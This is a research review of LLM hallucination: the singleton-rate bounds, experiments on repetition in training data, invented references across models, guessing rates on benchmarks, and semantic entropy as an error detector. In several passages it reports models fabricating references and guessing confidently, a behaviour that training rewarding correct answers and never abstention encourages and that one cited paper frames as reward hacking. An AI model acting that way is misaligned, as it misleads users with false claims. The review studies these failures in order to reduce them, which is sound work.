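Yona and colleagues object that abstaining discards too many correct answers. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of questions wrong and found that reducing its error rate to 5% through abstention would discard 52% of its correct answers. The loss depends on how often the model gives a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one. In the simulation, it did so for 71% of randomly chosen pairs of correct and wrong answers. At 85%, the top of the range they found in published studies of factual questions, the model would still lose about 28% of its correct answers. The loss falls below 5% only when the model ranks 95% of pairs correctly.

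The *Nature* experiment, which aimed for a less strict target, also lost correct answers. Gemini 3 Pro lost about 14% of them when the check reduced errors among attempted questions from 28% to 13%. This was worthwhile with a penalty of 1 for each error, but that depends on the size of the penalty. A model should lose few correct answers on facts that it has either memorised completely or never seen, because its confidence should differ greatly between the two. It loses more on facts that it has partly learned. Yona and colleagues would rather have the model give its uncertain answers and express its doubt honestly.

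In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described the subject correctly in 38.8% of cases. Llama hallucinated in 30.0% and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama abstained more often. But a model can also abstain too much. GPT-5 mini declined about half of the questions, which limits its usefulness. A threshold rule also discourages excessive abstention, since a model that abstains when its confidence is above the threshold t gives up points it could expect to earn.

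It is also unclear how much scoring causes hallucination. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues (2025) named two causes, a lack of knowledge and a reward for guessing, but didn't separate them empirically. The *Nature* experiment doesn't separate them either, because it shows which scores would favour adopting a consistency check but doesn't train any models under the new rules. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that training incentives matter. It used reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining, and moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

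Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, argues that better benchmarks are necessary but not sufficient. Benchmarks affect which models developers release, but they affect training directly only if developers also train on them. They also don't determine how a company weighs errors against abstentions in a medical or legal product. As evidence that training matters, Ravikumar cites AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets, on which training models to reason made abstention 24% worse on average across two pairs of models. He attributes this to rewards that give credit for a correct final answer and none for declining.

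## Do real models err as the singleton rate predicts?

Testing the bounds directly requires a model's error rate, its miscalibration and the singleton rate of its training text. Few developers publish their training text, so the closest tests use small models or artificial data. In these tests, models generally hallucinate more when more facts appear only once. Nobody appears to have made the same comparison for a base model and its real pretraining corpus.

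### Experiments with controlled data

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports the first experiments that deliberately varied the singleton rate, which it calls the monofact rate. The experiments began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The facts were IMDb film records, each with six items: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year.

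To control the singleton rate, they copied each record a random number of times, then drew 10,000 training statements from the copies. The numbers of copies followed a Pareto distribution, in which a few records get many copies and most get few. By changing the shape of this distribution, they could vary the singleton rate from 0% to 100%. Each trained model then generated 10,000 statements, and they counted any statement that wasn't a true record as a hallucination.

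The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly, from about 0% when no records were singletons to about 50% when all were. That slope is half what Kalai and Vempala's bound would have if miscalibration were constant, but miscalibration rose with the singleton rate, which lowers the bound. At a singleton rate of 100%, the sampling term for 10,000 statements is about 6 points at 99% confidence, so a hallucination rate of 50% is consistent with the bound if miscalibration was at least about 44 points. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied a lot between models and datasets. They used the bound as a guide to the direction of each effect and didn't try to confirm the formula.

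Bigram models also make errors unrelated to missing facts. Such a model uses only the genre to choose a year, so it may attach the year of one drama to the title of another. More distinct records in the training data create more chances for these mix-ups, and the Pareto method raises both the number of distinct records and the singleton rate. Some of the rise in errors may therefore come from the crudeness of the model.

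A second test changed miscalibration while keeping the singleton rate fixed. Miao and Kearns trained a bigram model on 5,000 statements, then counted every pair of neighbouring items in some of those statements again, as if the model had seen those statements once more. Repeating 312 statements, about 6% of the corpus, raised miscalibration considerably and in some cases halved the hallucination rate. The effect was strongest when the singleton rate was high. When they repeated nearly the whole corpus, miscalibration and the hallucination rate returned to their starting values, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

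Miao and Kearns attribute the drop in errors to repetition concentrating probability on statements the model has learned well, which leaves less for uncertain ones. The effect is still surprisingly large. With one extra copy of each, the 312 repeated statements are the starting point for about 12% of generated statements, up from about 6%. Even if all of those were correct, errors would fall by only about an eighth, so most of the halving must come from items that the repeated statements share with other statements.

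### Repetition in fine-tuned models

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small pretrained language models on 10,000 invented biographies, each with a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job title and employer. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and models trained on data with lower rates learned faster and hallucinated less.

They also trained T5-small on data with a singleton rate of about 28%, normally for two thirds of the run and then with 5% of the biographies repeated ten times. Its hallucination rate when writing freely fell by about 40%, but its error rate when completing prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" stayed about the same. Without the repetition, the model kept getting better at completing prompts, but its hallucination rate stayed high.

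The timing of the repetition had opposite effects on the two types of model. T5 models process the input with one component and generate the output with another, while GPT-2 models, like most chatbots, use a single component to extend a text word by word.

| Models | Repetition late in training | Repetition early in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small and T5-large | Less hallucination | Little change | Little change |
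| GPT-2 medium and large | More hallucination | 8–10% less hallucination | Little change |

The bound doesn't predict this pattern, because it sets only a minimum hallucination rate.

Miao and Kearns set the singleton rate in their controlled corpora and had a complete list of the true facts, so they could calculate miscalibration exactly, which is impossible for ordinary web text. But these corpora had no abstentions, no errors and hardly any clues from one fact to another, and the language models had already been pretrained on other text. The results support the direction of the theory without establishing that a base model would get 20% of real birthdays wrong if 20% of them appeared once.

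Kalai and colleagues write in *Nature* that follow-up experiments "largely corroborate" the link between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration. But Miao and Kearns's work isn't entirely independent of the theory. They thank Kalai and Vempala for discussions, and their two listed reviewers have the same initials and institutions as Kalai and Vempala.

Uzunoglu and colleagues found a similar trend in a much larger model, gpt-oss-20b, which they fine-tuned to propose chemical formulas with given properties. They counted an example as a singleton if no other example used the same set of elements. When they tested the model on unseen materials from the same database, a higher singleton rate led to more hallucinated formulas and also to more new formulas that were correct.

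They also checked whether variety in the training data could explain the benefit of one-off examples. Each training set had 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 sets of elements, and only the singleton rate changed, from 0% to 40%. The model still made more discoveries at higher singleton rates. This control addresses the weakness in the Pareto method, but it measured discoveries, not hallucinations. In another test, they trained the model on the same data three or five times. Calibration error then rose with the singleton rate, and discoveries no longer did. This fits their theory, in which miscalibration lowers the guaranteed rate of discovery.

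### How often a fact appears in real training text

Some developers have released both a model and its pretraining text, so researchers can count how often a fact appeared in that text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) did this for OLMo at six points during its training. The probability of a correct answer rose roughly with the logarithm of the fact's frequency, so each doubling in frequency raised it by about the same amount. The pattern appeared early in training, grew stronger over time and held across languages. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) takes a similar approach with models trained on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia. It measures how recall changes with the number of times a fact has appeared in training, because there may be no single moment when a model learns a fact.

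Gu, Jedidi and Lin (*NanoKnow*, 2026) also identified questions whose answers were missing from the training text. They studied nanochat, a family of small models pretrained on 97 million educational web documents. They took about 14,000 questions from two standard collections, Natural Questions (Google searches) and SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages). For each question, they searched for documents containing the answer and had another model check whether the text really answered the question.

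The larger nanochat models were more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in more than 50 documents as when it appeared in 1 to 5. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, showed no such effect and got almost nothing right. The table gives the results for a model with 1.9 billion parameters. The last two rows are derived from the published figures.

| | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
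|---|---|---|
| Answer found in the training text | 66% | 71% |
| Correct if the answer was found | 19.6% | 11.4% |
| Correct if it wasn't found | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Not correct, all questions | 87% | 91% |
| Share of these failures where the answer was in the training text | 61% | 69% |

As the theory requires, the model almost never gave a correct answer that was missing from its training text. But a model that had learned every answer in the text would have failed on only about 34% of Natural Questions and 29% of SQuAD. Most of the model's failures were on facts that appeared in its training text, presumably because it was too small to store them or they appeared too rarely. This is compatible with a minimum error rate, but the share of missing facts alone would be a poor predictor of this model's total error rate.

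The figures are approximate, partly because a correct answer in different words counts as a failure. With a more lenient automatic grader, accuracy on the answers found was 22% and 17%. Gu and colleagues also examined at most 100 documents per question, so they may have missed some answers.

### Why nobody has measured a real singleton rate

*NanoKnow* doesn't provide a singleton rate, because its rarest group includes answers found in up to five documents. Its questions also come from search users and Wikipedia readers, so they don't cover facts in proportion to how often each appears in the training text. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) relates hallucination to counts of short word sequences and key phrases in the RedPajama corpus. These counts don't give a singleton rate either, because a phrase such as "born on 3 July" can be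 common even if each person's birthday appears only once.

Counting facts is harder than counting phrases because a fact can have many wordings. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) describes this problem for an index that counts exact sequences in a huge corpus. A sentence with a different quotation mark or line break doesn't match, so the count is only a minimum. If a birthday appears three times in three wordings, an exact search for one of them makes it look like a singleton, which makes the estimated singleton rate too high. The index for the OLMo-2 models also leaves out the text from their final stage of pretraining.

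To test the prediction fully, researchers would take one type of fact from an open corpus, merge different wordings of the same fact and count how many facts appear once. They would then measure the base model's miscalibration and its errors on questions sampled as often as they occur in the corpus. Uzunoglu and colleagues leave it to future work to study the singleton rate across the stages of training, from pretraining onwards.

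### Invented references

The main mismatch between the theory and experience is in references to publications. Few titles should appear only once in the training data, so the bound permits a low error rate, yet models have often invented references.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) cites an early study in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely invented, often combining real authors with made-up titles. The problem continued in later models. For *GhostCite* (2026), Xu, Qiu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and checked about 332,000 titles against databases and web searches. Half of the titles had no match.

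| Model | Invented references |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 95% |

A manual check of 400 references marked as invented confirmed 98% of them.

Kalai and Vempala suggested limited storage as the cause. Kalai and colleagues suggest a broader cause, a poor model, meaning that either models of this type can't represent a long list of titles well or training didn't produce a good fit.

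If the explanation is right, models should do better on references that appear more often in their training data. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) tested this by asking GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computing topics. Of the 100 references, 19 were completely made up. For the other 81, the similarity between the model's version and the real reference rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. Above about 1,000 citations, GPT-4.1 reproduced the references almost word for word.

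Citation counts only approximate how often a paper appears in training text. An invented paper has no citations, so the correlation is about errors in the details of real papers. Differences in accuracy between those details also fit the explanation. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) notes that in references to real papers, models get the title right most often and the DOI, a publication's identifying code, least often. They also make many mistakes in volume and page numbers. Almost every mention of a paper includes its title, but many leave out the numbers.

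The large differences between models also suggest that error rates depend on the model as well as the facts in its training data. If models invented references mainly because titles were missing from that data, models trained on broadly similar web text should invent them at similar rates. But the developers also used different training data and post-training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how well each model stores facts.

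Missing facts could still cause more of the errors than the mismatch implies. Xu, Qiu and colleagues found that 28% of the references that models dated to 2000 were invented, compared with 99% of those dated to 2025. New papers have had little time to accumulate mentions, and papers published after the training data was collected are missing from it altogether. But an invented paper has no real date, so the trend may also arise because models tend to give invented papers a recent year.

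The way researchers ask for references adds to the errors. *GhostCite* asked for a fixed number of references, from 10 to 30, and Niimi required a structured list with no explanation. Both prompts made it hard for a model to abstain. A request for 30 different papers in a narrow field also forces a model to cite lesser-known papers, whereas the theorems weight each fact by how often it comes up. In *GhostCite*, the references that recurred most often across repeated runs were to well-known papers, such as the one that introduced the image-analysis network U-Net.

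If poor storage is the problem, looking references up should help, but the evidence is mixed. Turning on web search together with step-by-step reasoning had no consistent effect on the models in the *GhostCite* experiment. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models with real search results still invented 3% to 13% of web addresses. Those rates are lower than most in the table, but they come from different models and a different kind of error. Missing facts or limited storage can't explain why a model invents an address when it has been given the right page, so some of the errors must have another cause.

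### Deployed models differ mainly in how readily they guess

The error rates of chatbots depend heavily on post-training. The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, which covers only the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly, is in effect a guessing rate. It converts into the share of all questions answered wrongly:

**share wrong = (1 − accuracy) × guessing rate**

When the test came out in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). A few days later, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro had taken the lead. Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of questions correctly, compared with 39% for Grok 4, but its guessing rate was 88%, compared with 64% for Grok 4. As a result, it was wrong on slightly more of all questions than Grok 4, 41% compared with 39%.

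By autumn 2026, the guessing rates of leading models had spread much further apart. In October, Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported that Claude Opus 5.5 guessed on 50% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, and Gemini 4 Argon on 4%. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* put the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. Some models' accuracy can be calculated from the net scores that Artificial Analysis publishes.

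| Model | Accuracy | Guessing rate | Share of all questions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 65% (assumed) | 59% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 11% | 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 48% | 4% | 2–4% |

The accuracy for GPT-6.2 Astra is an assumption that makes it comparable with Opus 5.5. The limit for Argon is based on its net score falling outside the top three, the lowest of which was 46.

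Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly than Carbon but was wrong nearly four times as often. If Carbon had guessed as readily as Opus 5.5, it would have been wrong on 21% of questions instead of 5%. If it had kept its own guessing rate but matched Opus 5.5's accuracy, it would have been wrong on 4%. Nearly all of the difference in their errors therefore comes from how often they guess.

A low guessing rate doesn't require much knowledge. In September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis recorded was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. By the identity, it was wrong on at most 1% of all questions, however few it could answer.

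### Why these figures don't test the bound

Theorem 3 subtracts the calibration gap δ from the singleton rate, and nobody has published δ for these models. Post-training can make δ large by teaching a model to abstain whenever it lacks a fact. Suppose the singleton rate for facts of the kind in AA-Omniscience is 30%. Leaving aside the small deductions, a base model with δ = 0 would get at least 30% of such questions wrong. If Argon gets 4% wrong, its δ is at least 26 points, so its low error rate is not evidence against the theorem.

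A high error rate isn't evidence for the singleton-rate prediction either. GPT-6.2 Astra's wrong answers could come from facts missing from its training text, facts it stored badly or training that rewarded guessing. The benchmark doesn't distinguish between these causes, and nobody outside the company can tell them apart without the training text.

The choice of questions also affects the result, because benchmark designers look for questions that are difficult for models instead of matching how often questions come up in the training text. For the October 2026 version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although neither the models nor the singleton rate of their training text had changed.

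## Does the entropy of a model's own answers predict its errors?

People outside a company usually can't check whether its model's training text contained a particular fact, but they can ask the model the same question several times. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, the variation suggested that the model didn't know the date. Output entropy measures this variation. In most tests, wrong answers tend to come with higher output entropy than correct ones. But the measure fails when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, or when a question has many correct answers.

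### When output entropy measures ignorance

Suppose a model gives each date exactly the probability that it is correct, given everything the model has learned. Its output entropy then equals the answer entropy that remains after training. Both are zero for a birthday the model has memorised, 4.5 bits for one it has narrowed down to 23 dates, and 8.5 bits for one it has no information about.

The memorise-or-guess model comes close to this, although its abstentions add some entropy. If it abstains on 30% of attempts, its output entropy is 0.9 bits for a birthday it has memorised and 6.8 bits for one it has not. You could easily tell the two cases apart by asking the same question repeatedly.

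### Semantic entropy

A model can word one answer in many ways, so counting different strings of words would exaggerate its uncertainty. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by measuring entropy over meanings. Three of the four researchers had proposed the idea the year before, and their *Nature* article made it a standard method. It has three steps:

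1. Ask the model the same question ten times. The temperature, a setting that controls randomness, is 1, so the model draws its answers roughly according to its own probabilities.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. Another language model, GPT-3.5, judges this.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, scale the totals so that they sum to 1, and calculate the entropy over the groups. If the model's probabilities aren't available, use each group's share of the ten answers instead.

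Suppose you ask for Farid's birthday ten times and get "3 July" twice, "July 3" twice, "He was born on 3 July" once, "15 June" twice, "June 15" once, "1 January" once and "9 October" once. These are seven wordings but only four meanings:

| Meaning | Answers | Share | log2(1/share) | Contribution (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July | 5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 15 June | 3 | 0.3 | 1.74 | 0.52 |
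| 1 January | 1 | 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.33 |
| 9 October | 1 | 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.33 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | | 1.69 |

The semantic entropy is 1.69 bits, while the entropy over the seven wordings is 2.72 bits. If all ten answers had meant 3 July, the semantic entropy would have been zero no matter how the model phrased them.

The method can group answers incorrectly. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups, so it flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

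To test the method, Farquhar and colleagues also drew one answer at a low temperature, treated it as the model's best answer, and checked how well semantic entropy predicted whether it was wrong. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Across six models and five sets of questions, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.70.

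### Tests in 2026

Later results vary much more. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested four small models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, used ten models and eight sets of questions, including trivia, biomedicine and arithmetic. Two more comparisons, *Embedding Semantic Entropy* and *Does the Ranking Hold?*, appeared in November 2026. The second examined compressed models small enough to run on a personal device.

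| Test | Model | Questions | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Six models | Five sets | 0.79 (average) |
| Phillips and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 0.88 |
| | Qwen3 4B | TriviaQA | 0.84 |
| | Ministral 8B | TriviaQA | 0.82 |
| | Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | 0.75 |
| Villani and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Eight sets | 0.53–0.77 |
| | GPT-4o mini | Eight sets | 0.53–0.65 |
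| *Embedding Semantic Entropy* | One model | Five sets | 0.72–0.84 |
| *Does the Ranking Hold?* | Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 0.69 |
| | Qwen2.5 3B | TriviaQA | 0.89 |

Semantic entropy scored 0.88 for Llama 3.2 3B in one test and 0.69 in another, though both used TriviaQA. The lower score is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.86) because the model got only 12 of 200 questions right in that test. A simpler method, which measures how many words the sampled answers share and needs much less compute, scored 0.84 for Llama and 0.87 for Qwen, a statistical tie with semantic entropy.

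Villani and colleagues found that a single answer from a model can predict its errors about as well as many answers to the same question. They measured the entropy of the model's choice of each next word in the answer, and combined the average and the maximum into one score. This score beat semantic entropy on all eight question sets for GPT-4o mini, but the difference between the two methods across all 80 combinations of model and question set wasn't statistically significant. They set up and tested the score on the same answers, which may slightly overstate how well it works.

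One answer can be enough to reveal a model's uncertainty because the entropy of a whole answer equals the sum of the entropies of its successive words, averaged over the answers the model might give. For example, a model that is unsure of a birthday spreads its probability over many options when it picks the month and the day. Unlike semantic entropy, this approach also counts uncertainty about wording.

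### Confident errors

A model that always guesses the same date for a given person it doesn't know about has zero output entropy on that person but is almost always wrong. A model can also repeat a wrong date because the training text contained it. When the University of Oxford (2024) announced the *Nature* article, Farquhar said that the method won't catch a model's consistent mistakes.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 further samples from errors that varied. They tested four models on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the errors that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. The low AUROC on repeated errors follows almost from their definition. If every wrong answer has the lowest possible entropy, no correct answer can have less, so the AUROC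 can't exceed 0.5 except through chance differences between batches of samples.

As Qwen models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion, errors that varied from one answer to the next became much less common, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated errors, which semantic entropy can't detect, therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

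The number of errors that count as repeated depends on the temperature, which Tan and colleagues set to 0.5. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 90% to a wrong one-word answer and 10% to a single alternative. At a temperature of 1, all 15 samples will agree on the wrong answer 21% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them, which raises the wrong answer's probability to 98.8%, so all 15 samples agree on it 83% of the time.

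Other studies measured how common confident errors are in different ways:

- *Semantic Energy* (2025) looked at questions on which all of a model's answers had the same meaning. In some datasets, nearly half of these unanimous answers were wrong.
- Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked at errors on questions that a model had consistently answered correctly under a plain prompt. Between 10% and 40% of these errors exceeded a certainty threshold chosen to separate correct answers from wrong ones as well as possible.
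- A follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), *HACK*, put the range at 9% to 43%.

These percentages aren't comparable, because the first is a share of unanimous answers and the other two are shares of errors. The last two count only errors on facts the model knows, so missing knowledge can't explain those errors. Simhi and colleagues produced the errors by putting the questions in distracting settings, such as a child asking for help with a school project or a dialogue containing spelling mistakes, so the rates could be different in ordinary use.

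However, the confident errors overlapped between the two settings more than chance would predict. With semantic entropy as the measure of certainty, 17% of Llama's confident errors on TriviaQA occurred in both settings, compared with about 3% for random selections of its errors. Errors also tended to have higher probabilities after post-training. About a fifth of the Mistral base model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the post-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

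Confident errors limit how much abstention can reduce the error rate. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, its samples agree completely on 500 of them, and 100 of those 500 answers are wrong. A system that gives only the unanimous answers still has an error rate of 20% among attempted questions. A stricter entropy threshold isn't possible, because unanimous answers already have zero entropy. Phillips and colleagues found a similar limit when Ministral 8B answered biomedical questions. No entropy threshold brought the error rate among attempted questions down to 15% unless the model declined nearly everything. Guo and Li's theorem about limited memory predicts the same kind of obstacle.

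Other signals can separate some of these cases. Phillips and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer was correct. Among zero-entropy answers, it often gave the wrong ones a higher risk score, and combining it with entropy lowered the floor. Tan and colleagues added the activations of a second model that had read the first model's answer, which raised the AUROC for repeated errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. A second model helps because different models seldom repeat the same mistake. On questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time.

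### High entropy without errors

The opposite problem is high entropy without errors, which can occur when a question has several correct answers. For example, the model that names all 12 jurors equally often never errs. Farquhar and colleagues do not try to distinguish this kind of variety from ignorance.

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set had a single correct answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," had more than one. The third lacked the context needed to answer it, so a request for clarification counted as the correct response.

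They scored 16 measures of uncertainty on five models by discarding the most uncertain answers, up to 75% of the total, and measuring how much the accuracy of the remaining answers improved. A score of 0 means the measure did no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 is the best possible score.

| Questions | Semantic entropy | Confidence stated by the model |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 0.59 | 0.61 |
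| Several correct answers | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| One correct answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| All three kinds | 0.43 | 0.32 |

All 16 measures did worse when questions had several correct answers. Semantic entropy still helped predict errors, presumably because the models didn't know any correct answer to some of these questions, which raised the entropy of their answers. Asking a model to state its confidence worked slightly better than semantic entropy on questions with one correct answer, but its score fell by more than half on questions with several.

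### Putting earlier answers into the prompt

In *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to tell whether a model's answers vary because it doesn't know the answer or because the question has several correct ones. They ask a question, put the model's answer into the prompt as a possible answer, and ask again. A model that knows who is on the jury has no reason to change its probabilities when the prompt mentions one juror, but a model that doesn't know Farid's birthday may treat a suggested date as evidence and repeat it.

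The measure is the mutual information between successive answers. It is zero for the model with information about the jury, whose answers don't depend on the suggestion, however varied they are. Suppose another model has no information about Farid's birthday, and it repeats the suggested date half the time and otherwise picks one of the 365 dates at random. The mutual information between its first and second answers is then about 3.3 bits, which shows that it doesn't have the information.

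The argument is that if a question has several correct answers, repeated correct answers should be independent draws, so the true probability of a pair of answers is the product of their probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's distribution over pairs and the true one is then the sum of three terms: the mutual information between the two answers under the model, and the divergence of each answer's distribution from the truth. None of these terms can be negative, so the total divergence is at least as large as the mutual information.

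The score is only a lower bound, so a score of zero doesn't mean that the model knows the answer. A model that always gives the same wrong date has zero entropy, so its answers share no information and the method misses the error, as semantic entropy does. The method also misses errors from a model that ignores the suggested answer and guesses independently each time. Conversely, a model that knows all 12 jurors but repeats the suggested name half the time scores about 1 bit, even though it is never wrong. The method therefore works best if suggestions easily change a model's answers when it doesn't know the answer but rarely when it does.

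The comparisons by Goloburda and colleagues and by Villani and colleagues each covered at least 16 methods but not this one, so they don't show whether it beats semantic entropy. Some later work on ambiguous questions doesn't use answers at all. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that a model's answers can be a misleading sign of ambiguity because the model's ignorance affects them too, so it estimates ambiguity from the question's possible meanings instead. For "Who won the championship in 2024?", this means asking which championship the user might mean, which doesn't require knowing who won any of them. But this approach doesn't help with the jury question, which is clear and still has 12 correct answers.

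### Comparing entropy with the predicted error rate

None of these studies compares measured output entropy with the error rate that the formal bounds predict. AUROC can't provide that comparison because it depends only on how entropy ranks the answers. Doubling every entropy would change the predicted error rates but not the AUROC.

In the Farid example, if the model's probabilities matched the shares of the ten answers in the table, and each share were the true chance of that date being correct, the model's best guess would be wrong 50% of the time. The entropy alone, 1.69 bits, would put the error rate between 13% and 69% under the bounds derived earlier. If the error rate measured on many such questions fell outside that range, the model's answers varied too little for how often it was wrong (above 69%) or too much (below 13%).

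However, ten samples are too few to measure high entropies. Even if all ten answers differ, the entropy calculated from their shares is only log2 of 10, or 3.3 bits. A model that spreads its guesses over all 365 dates has a true output entropy of 8.5 bits, but its estimates will average about 3.3. A model that has narrowed the birthday to 23 dates has a true output entropy of 4.5 bits, but its estimates will average about 3.0. This underestimate matters little for flagging doubtful answers but would make any predicted error rate unreliable.

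The closest evidence is the calibration experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, which in effect test the min-entropy formula. If a model's most common answer has a share of 70%, the formula predicts an error rate of 30%. When they answered directly, nearly all the base models had error rates close to those the formula predicts, including on SimpleQA. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

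In other settings, post-trained models often erred more than the entropy of their answers predicted. Base models that reasoned step by step about grade-school mathematics erred less than predicted, because their most common answer was almost always correct even when many attempts led to other answers.

In *Beyond the Context Window*, Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues (2026) measured how the hallucination rate changes with entropy, using 2,000 answers based on retrieved financial documents. They averaged the entropy of the next word over the first 30 tokens. They found that 94% of low-entropy answers were faithful to the documents, while 72% of high-entropy answers were hallucinations. But they didn't derive a predicted rate, and two thirds of the high-entropy failures they inspected came from retrieving a misleading passage, which the arbitrary-facts model doesn't cover.

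A direct test would need a corpus in which researchers know which facts are missing, like the ones Miao and Kearns built. If a base model is calibrated and has enough memory, the probability of drawing a question on which its answers spread over all the candidates should be close to the missing mass, after allowing for abstentions. The semantic entropy studies couldn't check this because they used existing models whose training data the researchers didn't control.
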